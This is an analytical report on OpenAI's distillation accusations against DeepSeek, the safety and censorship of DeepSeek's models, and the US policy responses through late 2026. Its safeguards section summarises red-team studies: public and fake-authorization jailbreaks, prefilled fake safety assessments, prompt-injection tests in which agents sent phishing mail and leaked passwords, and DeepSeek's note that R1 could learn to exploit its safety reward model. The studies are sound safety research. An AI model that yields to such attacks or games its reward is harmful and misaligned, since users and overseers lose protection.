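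Signing the letter didn't flatly contradict the memo, in which OpenAI had accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. The letter also has an exception: "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns". OpenAI can say that this describes DeepSeek's conduct.

The exception is narrower than OpenAI's own rules, which forbid customers to build a competing model with ChatGPT's answers even if they give their real names, pay full price and hide nothing. It is debatable whether such a breach of contract counts as "unlawful", and the signatories don't define the word. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for the bad cases and oppose "sweeping restrictions". The February charge of free-riding is also hard to reconcile with the July description of learning from a competitor's technology as a good, long-standing tradition, unless OpenAI objected mainly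 to the concealment.

Forlini suspects that OpenAI also signed because it feared the government would decide which models companies may offer, having just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing". He did not explicitly oppose a ban, but Forlini thought his position was clear.

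OpenAI supported a letter against restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. This matters for the argument about investment because a ban would have removed the cheapest competition from OpenAI's home market. Either OpenAI didn't think those models endangered its business very much, or it feared the US government more than it feared them.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Amodei published a response that also rejected a ban, calling it protectionist and ineffective. But he wanted limits on chip exports and, as Willison quotes him, "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". This position is more consistent for a company worried about free-riding, because it accepts competition from open models and objects only to how some developers make them.

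### What the labs have earned and raised since

Distillation does not appear to be frightening investors away from American labs, which kept raising large sums after R1 and after the accusations of February 2026. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, the same day OpenAI sent its memo. Two weeks later OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Forlini reports that in July Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

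Sales grew as well. In November 2025, ten months after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that the company's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at the current rate) would pass $20 billion by the end of the year. Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the forecast in a letter to OpenAI expressing concern about its financing strategies and a possible request for government guarantees. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April.

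These figures rule out a collapse, but distillation could still have done harm. Without cheap Chinese models, the American labs might have charged more and grown faster still. Demand for AI was rising so quickly that a lab could lose customers to DeepSeek and still double its sales. The danger would be greater in a slower market, where lost customers would be harder to replace and the labs would still have to pay for the data centers they had already ordered.

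## The claims about missing safeguards and censorship

Besides its main accusation, OpenAI complained that copied models often lose their safeguards, the Taipei Times reported. These are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help in areas such as biology and chemistry. According to The Deep View, OpenAI blamed covert distillation in particular. OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censors subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square.

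OpenAI claims both that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak and that distillation is the reason. The first claim could be true without the second, so each needs its own evidence.

### How easily DeepSeek's models give dangerous help

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, published the US government's first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some tests used a common jailbreak, wording that tricks a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. In those tests R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

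CAISI also tested whether AI agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material they read while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. This serious weakness harms the user, so it has little to do with OpenAI's warning about biology and chemistry.

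When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in spring 2026, it measured only capability and cost. V4 was also a comparison model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. Those included V4, which apparently answered even more often than GLM-5.2.

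CAISI's biology test scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI also ran the American models with the extra filters their makers provide and the Chinese models without any, because someone who downloads the weights gets no filters. This fairly compares what a would-be attacker can get, but part of the gap between the American and Chinese results comes from the filters rather than from how the companies trained their models.

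The most direct evidence on V4 comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent V4 Pro harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused all of them when they asked directly. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official API:

- A jailbreak that pretends to put the model into a developer's test mode worked every time. Someone had written it for V3.2 and posted it on social media, and it needed no changes.
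- A false claim that the user had special authorization worked 99.6% of the time.
- A fake safety assessment, inserted at the start of the model's own response, also worked 99.6% of the time.

The public jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort and the hardest attack about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues report no results for an American model, and getting a detailed answer doesn't mean someone can build a working weapon. But their results support the view that V4's safeguards stop only people who make no effort to get around them.

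Someone who has the weights may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove a model's refusals altogether. In a November 2026 report written with the House China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of doing this to a recent Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars. American open-weight models have the same problem.

### What DeepSeek has published about safety

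DeepSeek's own account is more favorable. In its safety report, *DeepSeek-R1* lists an average score of 95.0 for R1 on six safety benchmarks, higher than OpenAI's o1 (93.6) and GPT-4o (92.2). Four of the six scores for each model come from HELM, an independent leaderboard run at Stanford.

These results conflict with CAISI's less than they seem to. Most of the HELM tests use direct questions, and FAR.AI also found that a DeepSeek model refused direct requests. The large differences appear when someone tries to get around the refusal.

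R1's average also depends on a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter checks users' messages against a list of keywords. It sends any conversation that matches to V3, which reviews it against a set of rules, and the service can then retract the answer. On HarmBench, one of the two benchmarks DeepSeek ran itself, the filter made a big difference:

| HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | With DeepSeek's filter | Without it |
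|---|---|---|
| V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| R1, final answer only | 96.3 | 58.0 |
| R1, answer and chain of thought | 89.3 | 35.0 |

For comparison, o1 scored 84.0 and GPT-4o 72.7 with whatever filters OpenAI used. DeepSeek says R1 did badly mainly on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for a famous song's lyrics. These are much less worrying than questions about nerve gas. But R1's score fell by another 23 points when the graders also read its chain of thought, because its reasoning often contained unsafe material that it left out of the answer. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warns about the same problem and reports a significant safety gap between R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

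DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 to the public add a similar filter. A careful company might add one, but a person who downloads R1 to get help with a poison would not.

In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, also rated 15 Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek, and put nine of the 15 in its medium-risk category. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous, so they are little help in judging DeepSeek.

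### Whether distillation weakens safeguards

Distillation could plausibly have the effect OpenAI described. A developer who wants to copy a rival model's skill at math might send it only math problems. These would give the teacher model nothing to refuse, so the student model's training data would contain no refusals to learn from.

Jahan and Sun tried this with a medical model called Meditron-7B in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025). They sent it 48,000 ordinary medical questions and trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. They then tested the models on handwritten harmful requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The trained Llama model gave unsafe responses to 86% of them, compared with 46% before the training and 66% for Meditron-7B itself.

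That experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of any further training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already refused most harmful requests. The models were trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Some also learned from a larger model's probabilities, while others learned only from the dataset's own answers.

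Distillation weakened the students' refusals, but much of the damage came from further training itself rather than from the teacher. On SORRY-Bench, the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered rose from 16% to 51% with a teacher and to 53% when it learned from the dataset without one. Qwen's results were also nearly the same either way. Only Llama was clearly worse off with a teacher. On HarmBench, it answered 12% of harmful requests at the start, 22.5% after training without a teacher, and 40% after training with one.

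The format of the training text also mattered, and it made more difference than whether there was a teacher model. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that separate a user's turn from the chatbot's, the distilled Gemma answered only 19% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

### Teaching a student to refuse

A developer could also copy the teacher's refusals on purpose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, did this with OpenAI's o1-mini. They had only its written answers, as a covert distiller would. They sent it about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, trained three students on its responses and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. The table gives the percentage of those prompts that got an unsafe response:

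| Student | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's responses | Trained on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all the responses made Gemma and Qwen less safe, even though o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. Llama's small increase in unsafe answers could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues suspected that part of the cause was the roughly one-third of responses that discussed a dangerous subject carefully instead of declining. A small model may learn from these to discuss the subject without learning to be careful. When they removed such responses, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, but Gemma did not. All three students also got worse at math.

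Other experiments have had mixed results. In *DART* (2026), a student picked up its teacher's reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher deliberately made to refuse almost all requests, including harmless ones. The student learned safer behavior from it without becoming equally unhelpful. Safeguards can therefore survive distillation, but the developer has to make an effort to preserve them.

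The small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, using about 800,000 examples, offer a more realistic test. R1 had been through safety training, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented none for the small models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* reports that the distilled model it tested was less safe than the original on every test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that six of the distilled models were slightly worse than the originals at recognizing risky content but gave fewer harmful responses. Extra safety training improved both.

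### Why this doesn't settle the cause of DeepSeek's weak safeguards

In most of these experiments, the student model already had safeguards it could lose. But V3-Base, the raw model behind V3 and R1, had not yet been through safety training. The safeguards in DeepSeek's finished models therefore had to come mostly from work the company did afterward, whether or not it copied from OpenAI.

DeepSeek did some safety training for R1. It assembled 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model for safety. But it used this reward model, along with the one for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. It found that more steps with these reward models could teach R1 to exploit them instead of behaving better. DeepSeek might have ended up with weak safeguards because it did too little safety training,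 whether or not it had distilled anyone's model. OpenAI's complaint that Chinese models are "cutting corners" on safety fits that explanation at least as well as it fits distillation.

Training a model to reason may also weaken its safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and DeepSeek's HarmBench scores without the filter show the same pattern. Both models started from V3-Base, so the difference must come from later training. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause if DeepSeek's account of R1 is true, but secretly training R1 on o1's answers could have had the same effect. The safety scores are consistent with either explanation.

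### Three kinds of censorship

A chatbot can censor a subject by refusing to discuss it, or by giving a slanted answer that leaves out important facts, repeats the government's position or makes something up. Both usually come from the model itself. The chat service can also use separate software to delete an answer after the model has written it.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each, and measured refusals and inaccurate answers. They used software instead of the consumer apps. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, the highest rate of the nine, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China.

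One Chinese model in the study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek once refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, and that a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. These results suggest that training on censored Chinese websites is not the only reason Chinese models do badly on such questions. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important part of the explanation, though their study can't prove it. Since 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release.

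### Whether newer releases censor more

DeepSeek's models became much more evasive in Chinese during the first half of 2025. China Media Project (2025) reported tests in which the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai asked successive releases 50 sensitive questions. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of them, the original R1 to 30% and R1-0528 to 2%. R1-0528 usually replied with official slogans instead of refusing outright. In English, though, it was slightly more open than the original R1.

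China Media Project links the change to DeepSeek's success. Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, and by the end of the month at least 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's models for public services. A company with government customers has good reason to be careful, but only the timing supports this explanation.

The trend did not continue with every release. V3.1, released in August 2025, repeated misleading Communist Party narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. These figures come from CAISI's first evaluation, as reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In December, CAISI still described the older R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. On an expanded set of questions in Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with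 about 26% of the party's talking points. CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 did not include a censorship test, so those reports don't establish whether V4 is more or less censored.

### What remains when someone else runs the model

Refusals and slanted answers persist when people run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers. TechRepublic makes this point about CAISI's results, which came from locally run weights. Answers aren't deleted when the weights are run this way, because the software that retracts them is part of DeepSeek's service and not of the weights.

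Tests disagree about whether DeepSeek censors less in English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which DeepSeek refused most often. Asking in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference, whereas SpeechMap.ai and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models censored much less in English. If the testers used DeepSeek's own app, that may explain the disagreement, because the app's filter could have blocked answers the model alone would have given, whatever the language.

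The filter DeepSeek described in its safety report could be used for political censorship as well as safety. Its published rules forbid help with weapons and drugs, but they also require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which in China include rules on political content. A company that runs R1 without the filter may therefore get a model that is less censored but also more dangerous.

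### Why neither claim is evidence of distillation

Weak safeguards are poor evidence of how DeepSeek trained its models, because a lab can neglect safety training without distilling, or distill heavily and add good safeguards at the end. OpenAI's claim about what caused the weak safeguards also assumes that distillation took place, so it gives a reason to worry if DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models but doesn't show that it did.

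GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, so DeepSeek's models can't have learned their censorship from ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The censorship must have come from other training data or from deliberate work by DeepSeek. This doesn't rule out distillation, because the company could have trained a model on OpenAI's math solutions and then taught it to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square.

Anthropic reported a connection between distillation and censorship, saying that DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions. But the evidence of distillation is the requests themselves, which would be equally strong evidence if DeepSeek's chatbot discussed Tiananmen freely.

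## The lawmakers who received the memo and what they did

The House China committee, which received OpenAI's memo, can investigate Chinese AI companies but can't send a bill to the House floor. In a report from its first year, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023), as the committee calls itself, said its task was to "investigate and submit policy recommendations" on the Chinese Communist Party's economic, technological and security progress. It can hold hearings, ask companies for documents and publish its findings. Members who want a new law have to take it through a standing committee such as Foreign Affairs, which oversees export controls.

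John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, still chaired the committee in February 2026, but its senior Democrat had changed since its 2025 report on DeepSeek. Ro Khanna of California succeeded Raja Krishnamoorthi in January, according to a House Select Committee on the CCP statement (2026). On 11 February, the day before OpenAI sent the memo, Khanna questioned witnesses as ranking member at a hearing on Taiwan (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Questions Witnesses During Select Committee Hearing*, 2026). Toner and Mahmood both cite the memo as a letter to the committee, without naming an individual recipient.

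### Moolenaar's statement

Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, responded the same day. He called DeepSeek's conduct "part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill" in a statement quoted in a Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle carried. He predicted that Chinese companies would keep distilling American models, "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek."

"Copy" is close to OpenAI's complaint about imitation models. "Steal" is stronger than the language in the published extracts and is a poor legal description of most distillation. "Kill" presumably means driving American competitors out of business, but OpenAI told the committee that its products were growing quickly.

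Moolenaar also blamed the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI presented the Chinese state as a rival, but its specific claims were about DeepSeek's employees and accounts associated with them. In the passages that Bloomberg and Reuters quote, OpenAI did not allege that the party had ordered anyone to distill the company's models.

Moolenaar's remark about building DeepSeek concerns the past, whereas OpenAI wrote mainly about DeepSeek's current methods and next model. He was probably drawing on the committee's 2025 report, which called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, but he left out that qualification. His prediction is better supported, since OpenAI had told the committee that distillation continued despite OpenAI's enforcement.

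Bloomberg also quoted Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, but his remarks were from 2025 and concerned sales of Nvidia chips. The article included no response from a Democrat, and Khanna does not appear to have published one. Khanna's later work on Chinese AI had a different emphasis. In September, after a congressional hearing on the need for a binding US-China agreement on catastrophic AI risks, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) announced that he was pressing leading Chinese AI companies. That doesn't imply sympathy for distillation, which Democrats on another committee had by then voted to punish.

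### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI wanted four kinds of help from the government. The table shows what had followed by early December 2026:

| OpenAI's request | What followed |
|---|---|
| Shared norms and best practices for defending against distillation | A White House promise of help in April, advice to companies in September and a bill on federal guidance in October |
| Intelligence about distillers | A White House instruction to share it, then a public advisory naming six Chinese companies |
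| Closing the loopholes that routers create | Proposals, but apparently no rule aimed at routers |
| Limits on adversaries' access to US computing power, cloud services and payment services | Proposals on remote access to chips and on sanctions, but no known new limit on payments |

The government did the most on intelligence sharing. OpenAI can see that an account is behaving suspiciously, but an intelligence agency may know who owns the company that pays for it. CNAS recommended in June that the NSA tell American developers who anonymous accounts are affiliated with and which networks resellers use. Few people at AI companies have security clearances, so CNAS suggested sharing most of this in unclassified form, as the NSA already does with defense contractors. The September advisory made some of the government's conclusions public. It is unknown how much the agencies have told OpenAI privately.

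Congress has a specific proposal on norms, an October bill under which NIST would write guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor made much the same complaint as OpenAI did about free-riding, arguing that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

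Companies could also help one another without a new law. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a text. If OpenAI and Google both received the same unusual prompt, the matching hashes would show them that someone was targeting both companies, and neither would have to share the prompt. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single word does, so a distiller could avoid a match by rewording each request. The database would need a type of hash that also produces matches for similar texts.

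Antitrust worries could still keep companies from sharing information. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, but CNAS explains that it doesn't clearly cover distillation, because a distiller misuses a commercial service instead of breaking into a network. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what companies may share.

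Calling routers a "loophole" understates how hard the problem is. The government could require an American routing company to check its customers' identities and keep records. But that wouldn't cover people who run the routing software themselves, and shutting down one copy doesn't affect the others. OpenRouter, a commercial service, lets users restrict their requests to models whose owners permit distillation, but a covert distiller can leave that setting off.

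According to CNAS, the House China committee had already found that two large resellers, CloseAI and BianXie AI, sent traffic over networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom, state-linked carriers that had lost their authority to operate in the United States. CloseAI lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses, so it is unlikely to stop reselling because OpenAI closes more accounts.

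OpenAI's request about computing power concerns the training stage. Keeping DeepSeek away from rented American chips would leave it with less capacity to train on ChatGPT's answers, though it could still collect them. CNAS expects the proposed Remote Access Security Act to extend US controls to people who use American-controlled chips from abroad. To address payments, it suggests that the Treasury warn banks about the resellers.

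### April 2026

Most of the official activity came in one busy fortnight in April, two months after the memo. Anthropic had published its own accusations in the meantime, with numbers, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI's memo prompted any of it. The links to the memo vary:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Link to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Representative Bill Huizenga introduces the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bloomberg presented it as a response to worries at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
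| 16 April | The House China committee holds a hearing | Mahmood's testimony cites and quotes the memo |
| Mid-April | The committee publishes a report on chips and AI | No direct link known |
| 22 April | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves Huizenga's bill | No direct link known |
| 22 April | Toner testifies to the Senate Judiciary Committee | The testimony cites the memo in a footnote |
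| 23 April | The White House issues a memorandum, NSTM-4 | No direct link known |
| 29 April | Two House committees open an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models | No direct link known |

At the committee's hearing, Mahmood relied on the memo for what OpenAI had seen and supported the company's request for "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". The testimony also covered spies inside American labs, the theft of model weights and the sabotage of training data. It isn't independent support for OpenAI's claims, because it largely repeated them to the committee that had already received them.

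Mahmood also argued that distillation would explain why Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. Mahmood thought independent innovation was very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation naturally would. But a lasting shortage of chips could also produce one, as could Chinese researchers learning from what American companies publish. Mahmood conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

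Mahmood also testified that early on, DeepSeek's researchers had "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples", citing DeepSeek's R1 paper. The committee's 2025 report had mentioned dozens of accounts. According to the paper, the few thousand examples used to start R1's training came from DeepSeek's own R1-Zero, so if Mahmood meant those, the citation doesn't support the claim.

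The committee's report, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", covered semiconductors as well as AI. According to The Edge Singapore, it urged Congress to have the Commerce Department "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", with penalties severe enough to deter China. OpenAI's four requests were mostly about prevention, so the committee's proposal was harsher.

In NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models (as quoted by CNAS). He told federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers, help them strengthen their defenses and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. These instructions cover OpenAI's first two requests almost exactly. But The Next Web stressed that the document was a policy statement, not an executive order or binding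 regulation, and that it came with no sanctions.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), Chairman Moolenaar welcomed the administration's actions and connected them to the committee's April report and to Huizenga's bill. He did not mention OpenAI's memo.

### The bill and the missing sanctions

Huizenga's bill, H.R. 8283, is the main attempt to penalize the alleged conduct. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group affiliated with FDD, the bill would have the government assess foreign attempts to extract the capabilities of closed American models and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The government could then impose sanctions on those responsible or add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that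 American companies need a license to supply with controlled goods. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are possible targets, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Washington to pass it. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

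In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants Congress to change it before passing it. She objects that its definition of extraction relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so OpenAI could affect who could face US sanctions by editing its rules. Maldonado would instead target people who combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. That would cover what OpenAI alleges about DeepSeek if the disguised accounts were fraudulent.

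Maldonado objects that the public list would probably rest on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks, and could harm organizations the companies had wrongly identified. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. A useful summary for DeepSeek would have to explain how OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek employees, which OpenAI has not done publicly.

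The administration can put DeepSeek on the Entity List without the bill, and it came close to doing so. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. The approval doesn't necessarily mean the panel accepted OpenAI's claims, since US officials have also investigated how DeepSeek got its chips.

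In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation as of mid-October. Hansen was still calling for such listings a month later.

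A listing might not do much to stop distillation. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or API answers as items under its export rules, so an American company might still be free to sell a listed lab access to its models. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, has made progress despite already being on the list. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST identified one of Zhipu's recent models as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

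CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers. The government would first sanction the resellers and ban AI services to the Chinese developers, then cut the developers off from the US financial system if they continued. The service ban would change little for OpenAI, which already declines to serve China, but would matter more to the router and cloud companies, which otherwise have less reason to turn customers away.

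### The November report

In April, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation that was mainly about the buyers of Chinese AI. They first wrote to the home-rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. In a letter that the House Select Committee on the CCP published at the start of the investigation, they argued that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

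Their report, "Beijing's AI Playbook", came out on 20 November. Airbnb was running customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based infrastructure, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. OpenAI had defended this kind of use in July by signing the open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models.

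The third of the report's five findings addresses distillation: "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In the published parts of its memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding but did not estimate how much this contributed to China's progress. Mahmood and Toner had both told Congress in April that the size of distillation's effect was uncertain. In the same finding, the report also accuses some American firms of "helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

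Besides OpenAI's claims, the chairmen had classified briefings, consultations with leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and the September advisory. The advisory's section on DeepSeek contains impossible dates, so it is weak evidence for any claim about R1 or V3. In describing their evidence, the chairmen name the advisory but not OpenAI's memo, though OpenAI may have been among the developers they consulted. Their report has a classified annex, so some of the support for its findings may never become public.

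Two of the report's five groups of recommendations directly concern distillation. "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" matches what OpenAI had asked for in February, and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" continues the committee's push for penalties. The recommendations are addressed to the rest of the government, and neither committee can put them into effect by publishing them.

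### Microsoft and ByteDance

Two days before the report came out, Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, objected to Microsoft's reported talks to sell AI cloud services to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and to let it use OpenAI's models. The committee asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026). Moolenaar called it "unacceptable" for a company with important Pentagon contracts to supply advanced technology to ByteDance, which he described as working hand in hand with the Chinese Communist Party.

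Under the reported deal, ByteDance would be a known customer buying from OpenAI's largest investor, without disguised accounts or unauthorized resellers. Moolenaar objected to the access itself, whether or not ByteDance ever trained a model on the answers.

The talks are still awkward for OpenAI, because in February it had asked the committee for limits on adversaries' use of American cloud services. With an open sale, it would at least be clear who was sending the requests, and a contract could forbid ByteDance from using the answers to build competing models. But Microsoft would receive the requests, so OpenAI might have to depend on it to notice if ByteDance began collecting training data.
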